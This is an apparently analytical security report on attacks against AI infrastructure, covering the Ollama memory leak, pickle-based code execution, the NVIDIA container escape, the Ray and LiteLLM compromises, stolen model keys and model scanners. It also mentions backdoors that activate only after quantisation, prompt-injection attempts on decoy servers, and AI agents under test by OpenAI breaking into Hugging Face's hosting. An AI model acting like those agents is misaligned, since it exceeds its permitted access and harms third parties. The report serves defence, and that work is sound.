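Suppose a file's header specifies a block of one million weights at two bytes each, but the file contains only 1,000 weights. The software reads 2,000,000 bytes, of which only 2,000 come from the file. The other 1,998,000 come from adjacent memory on the server. The software then quantises all of it as weights and saves the result in a new model.

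Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), which identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-7482, reports that the exposed memory can contain other people's prompts, the system prompts of running models, and keys for other services. Ollama can also upload a finished model to another server, which let an attacker collect the data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that neither function requires a login, so an attacker needed only a network connection to the server.

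This part of Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program from reading past the end of a list, but the developers had used a feature that bypasses this protection. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw by checking the stated size against the actual size. Several later versions were already out when Cyera's advisory appeared on 5 May 2026.

Jeremy Brown had reported almost the same flaw, which he found with the help of AI tools. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) credits him and gives the flaw a different number, CVE-2026-5757. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, got no reply, and listed no patch when it published the flaw on 22 April. Two researchers found such similar mistakes within months, so an attacker could have found them too.

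The updater in Ollama's Windows version also had two related flaws. It didn't check the signature on new installers, though the macOS version did, and it let an update place files outside the intended folder. An attacker who controlled the server the program contacted for updates could therefore run code every time the user logged in. The security company Striga disclosed the flaws on 27 January 2026, and The Hacker News reported in May that they were still unpatched.

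### One mistake copied between serving engines

A large model often runs as several processes on several machines, so the serving engine has to pass messages between them. Many engines use the messaging library ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. This is reasonable on a closed network of trusted machines, but several engines used the function on connections that were open to the wider network and required no login. Anyone who could connect could send a pickle that ran code on the server.

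Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in late 2025, traces how this mistake spread. The company found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then looked for it elsewhere. According to a comment at the top of SGLang's vulnerable file, its developers had adapted the file from vLLM. Modular borrowed from both projects for its Max Server.

| Software | Flaw | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data (October 2024) |
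| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Required a code on each message that only holders of a shared key can produce (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format (June 2025) |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Had not fixed it when Oligo published |
| SGLang | None at that time | Fixed it only partly |

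These fixes aren't equally strong. NVIDIA's blocks attackers who don't have the key, but not one who has taken over a machine and has the key. DigiconAsia notes that vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable, so the new default didn't protect companies that had chosen to keep the older engine.

SGLang's fix was only partial, and in 2026 Orca Security reported three more cases of unsafe unpickling in the software. Two of them, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, let an outsider run code without logging in if the operator had exposed certain optional features to the network. One of these features generates images and other media, and the other splits a single model's work between machines.

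Oligo also scanned the internet for the greeting that the ZeroMQ messaging library sends when a connection opens and found thousands of open connections. Some clearly belonged to working AI servers. But plenty of unrelated software also uses ZeroMQ, and the greeting doesn't show whether a program unpickles the data it receives.

### A way out of the container

GPU clouds often run each customer's software in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs on the machine. Containers on one machine share an operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. Many providers use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to give containers access to the GPU.

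Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Each time a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program on the host machine with full administrator rights. The helper inherited settings from the customer's container, including an ordinary Linux setting that can make a program load extra code when it starts. A customer could use this setting to make the helper load code from the container and run it outside the container, with control of the whole machine. The customer could then read or change the data and models of everyone else on that machine.

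The attack took three lines of container configuration, while the Toronto team's GPUThor attack on a GPU with error correction took about four days of preparation. A provider worried about customers attacking each other should probably update its container software before addressing bit-flip attacks.

NVIDIA learned of the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025 and published a fix on 15 July. The flaw affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, though some only in one mode. On 18 July, an entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* recorded no known exploitation. But Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit in 2024, and says it used comparable flaws to reach customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean. It recommends separating customers with virtual machines rather than relying on containers alone.

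### How many Ollama servers are open to strangers

In *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne's research group and Censys, which scans the internet, counted Ollama servers that anyone could connect to. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives a total of 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days. Most of them were not there for long:

| Group | Number of hosts |
|---|---|
| Seen at least once | 175,108 |
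| Seen exactly once | About 63,000 (36%) |
| Seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 (13%) |
| Online 87% of the time on average, and running models | About 5,000 |

The scans made 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day, so they saw at most that many hosts on an average day. The headline total of hosts is therefore at least seven times the average daily number. The 23,000 persistent hosts, which account for nearly 76% of all observations, matter most to an attacker who wants computing power that someone else pays for.

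SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of hosts advertise tool calling and describes them as able to run code and reach other systems. That description probably overstates the danger. In Ollama, the tool-calling label means that the model can write a request to use a tool. The application that sent the prompt normally supplies the tools and carries out the request, so the label does not show that a stranger could use the host to run code or open the owner's files.

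Cyera's advisory gives a higher total than SentinelLABS, about 300,000 exposed servers, but no method, so the difference is hard to interpret. Cyera also writes that Ollama accepts connections on every network interface by default, while SentinelLABS writes that it accepts them only from the same machine unless the owner changes a setting. SentinelLABS is right about the ordinary program, but the official container image does listen on every interface, which may explain Cyera's statement.

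About 48% of the hosts had a model in the same 4-bit version of GGUF. Egashira and colleagues showed that a supplier can hide harmful behaviour that appears only when somebody converts a model to this family of formats. An attacker who targeted one popular format could therefore reach a large share of users. A scan can identify the format but not a backdoor, so it cannot show how many of these models contain one.

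Warning the owners is difficult too. SentinelLABS couldn't assign 16% to 19% of the hosts to a type of operator, depending on how it classified the networks. Many of the others were on home internet connections, which have no security team to contact.

### GPU monitoring on the public internet

NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter collects readings of how hot and how busy each GPU in a server is and publishes them on a web page for other monitoring software. The page has no login by default, so it should be reachable only from inside the operator's network.

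Researchers at the security company Lava ran four scans between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers with this page open to the internet. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that these servers covered more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations. The page gives each GPU a unique ID, so a scanner can avoid counting the same card twice when a server changes its address. Ollama offers no such ID, so Lava's total is more reliable than the Ollama count.

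The readings reveal what hardware an organisation owns and how heavily it is used, but no prompts, frames or weights. They might interest a competitor, but an attacker would learn more from a second monitoring tool, Node Exporter, which Lava found open on 12,096 hosts with the fast network adapters common in AI clusters. Some of these hosts' pages listed the exact operating system and firmware versions, which makes it easier to look up known flaws.

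About a quarter of the DCGM Exporter hosts also exposed a debugging page, which was the source of CVE-2026-47483. A caller can keep some requests to the page open for as long as they choose, and these use memory while open, so enough simultaneous requests can crash the monitoring program. The operator then can't see the state of the GPUs, and other work on the machine may slow down. Aqua Security describes the same weakness in other monitoring tools, including Node Exporter.

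Lava first blamed the operators for leaving the debugging page on, then found that NVIDIA's official container enabled it by default. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 28 July 2026, and the page is off by default from version 4.8.2. The fix doesn't hide the readings themselves, so operators still have to block access with a firewall, and they don't always know that this is their job. The largest group of exposed machines was at Voltage Park, a GPU cloud, which confirmed that its customers had installed all of the exposed DCGM Exporters and most of the Node Exporters.

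### From exposed to attacked

A server is exposed if strangers can connect to it, vulnerable if it also runs a flawed version with settings that let the flaw work, and attacked only if somebody has used the flaw. The number of servers can fall quickly from one stage to the next. In Lava's figures, over 2,000 servers published readings and roughly 500 had the debugging page open. Help Net Security doesn't mention anyone crashing an operator's monitoring.

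The Ollama counts measure only how many servers were exposed. Neither Cyera nor SentinelLABS reports how many hosts were running a version older than 0.17.1, so nobody can calculate from their counts how many servers were leaking memory. Even an older version number wouldn't prove that a server was leaking, because its operator may have blocked the affected function. A scanner could confirm a leak only by exploiting the flaw, which is usually illegal without the owner's permission.

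Some of the servers that a scan finds are decoys, which researchers set up to look like open AI servers and record who attacks them. A scan will count these unless it filters them out. A home connection may also change its IP address every few days, so a scan that identifies hosts by address can count one computer many times.

Scans also miss serious problems. They can't detect the flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit from outside, because the attacker is already a customer on the machine. Wiz advises companies not to use internet exposure to decide which machines to patch first. Evidence of attacks has to come from other sources, as it has for Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many machines.

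Most of the companies behind these audits and scans sell security products, so they have a reason to overstate the problem. Their estimates of how many people are at risk deserve more doubt than the flaws they reported, most of which the developers confirmed and fixed.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

A scan of a model repository can examine the files themselves instead of just detecting that a server exists. In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched Hugging Face for code that would run on loading, analysed what it did, and found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. Some opened a connection that would let the attacker control the computer, and some stole passwords saved in a browser.

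The monitoring covered more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and about one model in 7,700 was malicious. A user's risk could be much higher or lower, because people don't choose models at random. A popular model from a known company is probably safer than average, and a new upload whose name resembles a famous model's is probably riskier.

Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's files, published a newer and much larger count in April 2025. It had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These issues are warnings that someone ought to look into, and a suspicious one can be an unusual function that the author put in a pickle for a good reason. The 91 are models whose code the researchers judged to be malicious, so comparing the two numbers can't establish whether attacks became more common between the studies.

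Both scans look for harmful code, so neither would find a backdoor that exists only in the weights.

### Models inside phone apps

App stores are convenient to survey because researchers can download the same packages as everyone else. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes the usual method. The researchers unpack each app and search it for signs of machine-learning software. They then try to load every likely file with the matching software and count it as a model only if it loads. This avoids false hits but misses encrypted files and private formats, so the count is a minimum.

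*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), the best-known survey of how well apps protect their models, covered 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese stores. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of the apps that used machine learning didn't protect their models at all, and the researchers could extract models from 66% of those that did. If that rate held for every protected app, models could be copied from about 80% of the machine-learning apps (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66).

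These percentages apply only to apps that contain machine learning. In the later collection by Zhou, Gao and colleagues, only about 0.4% of the apps contained TensorFlow Lite code. That count excluded every other framework and is weak evidence of how many apps use machine learning today.

A copied model file may not be usable on its own. An image classifier, for example, may output only category numbers, and the category names and the code that prepares each image may be stored elsewhere in the app. A tool called DeMistify handles much of this automatically. According to *NeuroDeX*, it extracted models together with the parts of the app that support them and successfully ran 82.73% of the models.

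None of these surveys shows how much the developers stood to lose. Some apps contain a free public model, while others contain one that took years to develop. An unprotected public model gives a thief nothing new, although an attacker can still use its weights to fool the app.

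## Incident reports and decoy servers

In the attacks that companies and security researchers have reported, intruders mostly got in through stolen keys, tampered software packages and systems that required no login. They usually wanted computing power or access to other people's accounts. Reports of criminals fooling a model or stealing its weights are much rarer.

### Ray's missing login

Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over a cluster of machines, runs whatever code its users send it. It didn't check who was sending the code, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over the network could take over the cluster.

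Researchers reported this and four other flaws to Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, in late 2023. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022. It argued that Ray is designed to run code and that users should keep it on a trusted network, though it planned to add a permission check in a later version. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8, but the public catalogue marked it as disputed, and many security scanners ignore disputed flaws.

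Anyscale has a point, since many internal tools rely on a firewall. But Oligo found that many ready-made configurations for installing Ray opened the dashboard to every network interface, and that an official installation guide encouraged this, so a user who followed the instructions could still be exposed.

By March 2024, Oligo had found hundreds of clusters that attackers had taken over, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Most were mining cryptocurrency for the attackers or had a hidden connection through which the attackers could send commands. Oligo could see many of these commands in the clusters' job histories. The first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo traces the campaign back to 5 September 2023, but only because an internet address linked to that miner had been accepting connections since then. This is weak evidence of an earlier break-in.

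The machines held database passwords, login keys for other computers, and keys to accounts at OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. Oligo saw that the attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack. For most of the other credentials, it describes only what a thief could do with them. Its often-repeated figure of almost a billion dollars is an estimate of what the machines and computing power within the attackers' reach were worth, and the victims' losses are unknown.

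### ShadowRay 2.0 and the 230,000 servers

A different group was exploiting the same missing login in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the group used Ray's scheduling to run a miner on every machine in a cluster, then used captured clusters to search for others. Comments in the attack code suggest that a language model wrote some of it.

To stay hidden, the attackers limited themselves to about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one machine, a miner was using almost 24 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle. The attackers also shut down rival criminals' miners.

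One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers took database passwords from some victims. Another server gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers could therefore have stolen a company's models, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't show that they did.

GitLab, which hosted the attackers' code, removed their account on 5 November, and they were using GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened another account within two hours. Removing the accounts interrupted the campaign but left the victims' dashboards open.

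Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The researchers confirmed only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys. Some later accounts do not clearly distinguish exposed servers from compromised ones. The US agency CISA later listed another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, so adding a login would not solve all of Ray's security problems.

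### A poisoned security scanner

LiteLLM gives an application access to many companies' models through one interface, so it often holds the API keys for all of them. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public site where Python developers download packages.

The attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Attackers had broken into Aqua before, and the company then replaced its keys, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that an intruder with one working key could have used it to collect the new ones. Researchers attribute the attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

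On 19 March, the attackers changed Trivy's version labels on GitHub to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy without pinning it to an exact version. As Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains, it therefore downloaded the malicious release, which stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On 24 March, the attackers used this token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

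The malware in LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 collected cloud passwords, login keys and environment variables, which are settings where programs often store keys. In 1.82.7, it ran when an application loaded the infected part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8, it also ran whenever any Python program started, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

This addition led to the attack's discovery. The malware started a new Python program, which started the malware again, and so on. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed the problem when his computer ran out of memory, traced it to LiteLLM and published his findings. If the attackers had tested their code better, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

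### How long the March versions were available

Published accounts of how long the packages were on PyPI range from 40 minutes to five and a half hours. Xygeni gives the longest time, counting from the first upload until the files were deleted at about 16:00 UTC. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, distinguish this deletion from the earlier quarantine, when PyPI blocked the packages. They put the quarantine about 40 minutes after the upload at 10:39.

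PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) instead gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which would put the quarantine at 13:11. PyPI received its first malware report at about 11:58, an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, but LiteLLM's figure would put the quarantine earlier, at 11:19. PyPI's figure is more believable, since PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) sensibly advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

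The download counts also differ. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000, while PyPI later counted over 119,000. PyPI's figure is equivalent to about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700. This suggests that nearly half of all installations fetched the newest version automatically instead of using a pinned one. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

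PyPI recommends waiting before installing any new release, for example for three days. This would have protected users from both poisoned versions. Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in that time, and developers have to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

In August, Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. CloudSEK's estimates range from 2,100 to nearly 2,500 organisations. These are potential exposures, not confirmed break-ins. A company's name could appear in the archive only because a customer's computer held a password for one of its services.

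### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM made its release process much stricter after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company signed its container images, published through a private repository, and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. Attackers still got a malicious version out on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM says in its summary that its pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0.

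The first explanation was that the attackers had probably used a recently patched software flaw to enter one of LiteLLM's internal systems. Jensen and Wang (2026) corrected this two days later in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. In May, LiteLLM had accidentally put a master key in a public repository. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but never revoked the key.

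In October, an attacker used the key and obtained three engineers' GitHub tokens. One token let the attacker switch off a protection and alter the release process, the second let them approve the release, and the third let them delete the records. The altered process took its code from a repository called "Berri-AI" instead of the real "BerriAI". The signature on the result was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the malware.

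Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and that the infected container images were available until 14:20. Customers who used the official container image were safe in the March attack, but this time anyone who asked for the latest image could have received the malware.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within hours, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon logins to see whether they gave access to AI models. In a few cases, they also listed the victim's users and access keys.

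LiteLLM could have prevented the October attack by revoking one key in May. Aqua made a similar mistake in March. It had also begun to deal with a leak but left an attacker with a working key. After a leak, a company has to revoke every exposed key, then check whether anyone used one before it stopped working.

### What thieves do with an AI key

A thief who steals a key to a commercial model can run up charges on the victim's account or sell access to others. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. It doesn't require a flaw in the model, because the provider receives a valid key and answers as usual.

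According to Wiz, at least 14 platforms for building and running AI applications reported security incidents in October and early November 2026. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the intruders often targeted environment variables, where customers keep their keys. Wiz found no flaw that all the platforms shared, and it had too little evidence to blame one group. Fireworks AI detected its intrusion on 6 October, so the poisoned LiteLLM release of 21 October can't have caused it.

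Fireworks said that someone had used internal credentials to reach the environment variables of a limited number of accounts, and that it had found no sign of access to models, training data or prompts. Another platform, Northflank, told its customers to assume attackers had all their environment variables. A third, Zeabur, announced it would close because of its incident.

Wiz followed two stolen keys in detail:

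| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First test by the thief | One request within 30 minutes | One request within 30 minutes |
| Heavy use began | On the fourth day | After seven days |
| Heavy use lasted | 30 hours | 13 hours |
| Requests | About 800,000, of which about 90% succeeded | About 1.7 million, of which over 1 million succeeded |

At list prices, the two cases together cost more than $100,000, or about six cents per successful request. One address sent all 1.7 million requests made with the second key during those 13 hours. A group that resold access seems to have obtained that key.

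If the factory's vendor checks its bill once a month, it could lose tens of thousands of dollars before noticing a stolen key. Two cheap measures could limit the damage. A daily spending limit would cap the loss once heavy use began, and an alert for requests from an unfamiliar address could catch the thief's first test several days earlier.

Social media users have reported other losses, including $371,000 in cryptocurrency that thieves allegedly took using keys stored on a platform called Railway. Nobody has independently verified these reports.

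### Ultralytics and the shortage of edge cases

The clearest incident connected with edge AI happened in December 2024. Ultralytics publishes YOLO11, a popular model for finding objects in images that a camera vendor might use. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that an attacker broke into the account for the company's PyPI package and uploaded versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which contained a cryptocurrency miner. The company's founder confirmed the attack and released a clean version. Users then reported that versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were also infected.

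Even this was mainly an attack on developers, because the miner ran on computers that installed the Python package. A factory camera normally runs a converted model in a small runtime and does not need the package, so the miner would probably have reached the vendor's training machines but not its cameras. An attacker with access to the training machines could have altered the detector before the vendor shipped it, but the public reports describe only mining.

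Few other public incidents involve edge devices. Researchers have copied models from phones and cameras, tampered with them and fooled them with stickers, but none of the incident reports here describes a criminal doing so. This may be because the cloud has easier targets and because attacks on edge devices are hard to notice. A rival who buys a camera and copies its detector doesn't touch the vendor's network, so the vendor has no logs to examine.

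### What decoy servers record

Security companies also learn about attacks from decoy servers, or honeypots. An ordinary company has no reason to connect to one, so most visitors are attackers or researchers scanning the internet.

Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers tried to run commands, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. Some also tried prompt injection, so attackers use it outside laboratories. But a decoy has no real user or private files, so these attempts don't show how often prompt injection works on a real assistant.

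GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its own decoys. The number of attackers may be far smaller, because a single automated program can produce a huge number of sessions, as when the thief sent 1.7 million requests from one address.

Decoys are good at detecting attackers who try every server they can find. They are much worse at detecting someone who has chosen a particular victim, because that person has no reason to visit a decoy. Decoys also reveal little about model theft unless they contain a model that looks worth stealing.

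### Other malware, and an AI intruder

Other malware has targeted servers that run AI software. A campaign called PoeLLM infected more than 3,400 of them, and a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) spread through Langflow, a tool for building language-model applications. ENCFORGE, ransomware that targets model files, could seriously harm a company with no backup of a model that took months to train. Researchers have observed it in only one session, so it is too early to call it a trend.

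In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's hosting system. This was still an attack on hosting software, and Hugging Face would have had to fix the same weakness if a person had exploited it.

### Copying through an API

The main exception to this pattern of ordinary break-ins is copying. In 2026, AI developers reported that others had collected their models' answers on a large scale through APIs to train imitations. This attack uses what the model has learned and requires no break-in, only accounts and either money to pay for the answers or stolen keys that bill someone else.

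It is hard to prove from outside that a company has trained a rival model on a developer's model's answers. The developer can see who sent the requests and what they asked, but usually not how the answers were used. A million similar questions might come from a company training a rival model, or from one testing whether the product is good enough to buy. Many accounts coordinating on similar questions would be stronger evidence, but only the developer has the records. A disputed accusation therefore requires an independent examination of those records and, ideally, of the accused company's training data.

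### What the reports miss

AppOmni's security chief, Cory Michal, said in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that the March attack on LiteLLM was more serious than most earlier incidents involving AI tools because it was a supply-chain compromise, not just prompt injection or abuse of a model's behaviour. The other cases mostly support his emphasis on ordinary software security. But the evidence is skewed, because security vendors report what their own products and researchers can see. Oligo, the source for both Ray campaigns, sells software that detects such attacks. Wiz, which supplied the figures for the stolen keys and the October downloads, sells cloud security. Neither company would be likely to hear about an attack on a model through its physical surroundings, such as a sticker that fools a factory's camera.

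Attackers who steal computing power also leave obvious signs, such as a large bill or a slow machine, whereas a successful attack on a model may look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the factory makes 100 cracked parts a day and its detector normally misses two. If a dishonest supplier uses a sticker to get one more past it each day, the average rises to three. Random variation alone often produces three misses in a day, so nobody would suspect an attack. Over a month, the total would rise from about 60 to 90, a noticeable increase, but the factory would see it only if it found the cracked parts that its detector had passed.

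Copied models and backdoors are similarly hard to spot, so attacks on models could be common even if few appear in the public record. The record is still good evidence that ordinary break-ins are common.

| Case | Way in | What the attackers got or sought | What they exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, reported in 2024 | Ray dashboards with no login | Computing power and password hashes | Ordinary software weakness |
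| Ultralytics, 2024 | A package's publishing account | Computing power | Ordinary software weakness |
| ShadowRay 2.0, 2025 | Ray dashboards with no login | Computing power and database passwords | Ordinary software weakness |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A poisoned scanner that stole a publishing token | Passwords and keys | Ordinary software weakness |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Part of its hosting system | Access to the system | Ordinary software weakness |
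| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A leaked key that nobody had revoked | Passwords and keys | Ordinary software weakness |
| AI developer platforms, late 2026 | Varied or still under investigation | Keys to paid models | Ordinary software weakness, as far as anyone knows |
| PoeLLM, the Langflow botnet and ENCFORGE | Servers that run AI software | Control of servers or, for ENCFORGE, model files to hold to ransom | Ordinary software weakness |
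| Visitors to Wiz's decoys, 2026 | Imitation LiteLLM and MCP servers | Credentials and computing power | Mostly ordinary weaknesses, with some prompt injection |
| Copying through APIs, reported in 2026 | Normal requests to the model | Answers for training an imitation | The model's learned behaviour |

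## Trials of model signing, scanning and provenance records

Poisoned packages and malicious model files cause harm when someone runs a file that isn't what they think it is. To reduce this risk, a vendor can choose formats that carry no code, scan files before opening them, check signatures, and record how it built each release. Researchers tested several of these practices in 2025 and 2026 and found ways to bypass most of them.

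### Files that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. For example, if an entry describes a 3 by 4 grid of 16-bit numbers in the first 24 bytes of the weights, the loader copies those bytes into memory and arranges them in a grid. The file has no way to make the loader call a function, as a pickle can.

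*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers the format secure and cites two independent audits. A program that reads files in that format can still have bugs, as Ollama's GGUF reader did.

Pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues checked 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and about 45% contained a pickle file. Publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle beside the new file, so a user can still load the pickle by mistake.

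Safe weights can also come with unsafe code, as the flaws in diffusers showed. Keras, another machine-learning library, has a safe mode that blocks code hidden in a model's layers, but Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still loads files from version 2.12 and earlier in the old, unsafe way. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) showed that a model can also misuse TensorFlow's ordinary functions, and that scanners on model repositories miss some of these cases.

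### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and check the functions it would call against a list of forbidden ones. An attacker can get past such a scanner by using a single dangerous function, from Python or its add-on packages, that the developers left off the list. Loading a legitimate model takes few functions, so the software can instead use a list of permitted functions and refuse all others, including those nobody has thought of.

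Kellas and colleagues tested both approaches on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, later ran more tools on the same files. The last two tools in the table run the model and monitor what it does.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
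| PickleScan | Mainly a forbidden list | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and other checks | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Watches loading | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Watches loading and inference | 47 | 0 |

This test probably overstates how well the scanners work, because 82 of the 84 malicious models came from earlier searches for malware on Hugging Face. Scanners did worse on new uploads. Ali and Case used their own tool, ModelShield, to examine 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of these, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. Nobody knows how many malicious models ModelShield missed. Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware, one of which had been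 online for three days and had 108 downloads.

Scanners can also fail before they check a file against a list. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes uploading the same malicious pickle to Hugging Face under different file extensions. The site's pickle scanner flagged the file under four extensions and reported "not a pickle" under three others.

A permitted list has a weakness because it checks a function's name, not what the function does. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious models of three kinds, and PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of them. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped all 2,000 models of two kinds, but only 39 of the 1,000 models of the third kind, where the victim had first installed a package that replaced a permitted function with a harmful one. However, an attacker who can get a package installed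 can usually run code without a model.

The bigger problem with permitted lists is that they block harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files contained a model that PyTorch's loader would reject. The factory's vendor might well choose YOLO11, and the loader rejected all 51 YOLO11 models in their test. When a loader blocks harmless models, users tend to switch the protection off.

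PickleBall tries to avoid this by analyzing a library's source code to find which functions its models need. Listing these functions took 14 seconds for a typical library, and using the list slowed loading by about 2%. But PickleBall loaded only 15 of the 51 YOLO11 models, partly because the models and the library used different names for the same functions.

### Loading a model in isolation

ModelShield runs a model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. It raises an alarm if the requests match any of 195 harmful patterns, such as reading a login key and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. Half the models took 12.3 seconds or less to check, which is fast enough for a repository to check new uploads.

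Its score of 47 out of 84 understates its performance. Of the 37 models it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Four crashed before doing any harm, and one contained no malicious code. The other nine needed Windows or software that wasn't installed. These misses are more worrying because code that does nothing on the test machine may run on the customer's. Pradhan and colleagues warn that malware can also detect a test environment and do nothing there.

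Isolation can limit the damage from an undetected attack. The factory's vendor could open a downloaded model on a temporary virtual machine with no network connection or passwords, save the weights as safetensors, and delete the machine. Malicious code might still run there, but it would find nothing worth stealing and couldn't send data out. However, a tool like ModelShield can miss an attack on a machine with no network, because it reports some thefts only when data leaves the machine. The vendor could give the machine a fake network to get both protection and a warning.

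### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how the standard works.

The publisher's software first computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. The manifest for the factory's detector might look like this, with invented hashes cut short:

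| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| detector.safetensors | 9f2c… |
| settings.json | 41ab… |
| prepare_image.py | c07e… |

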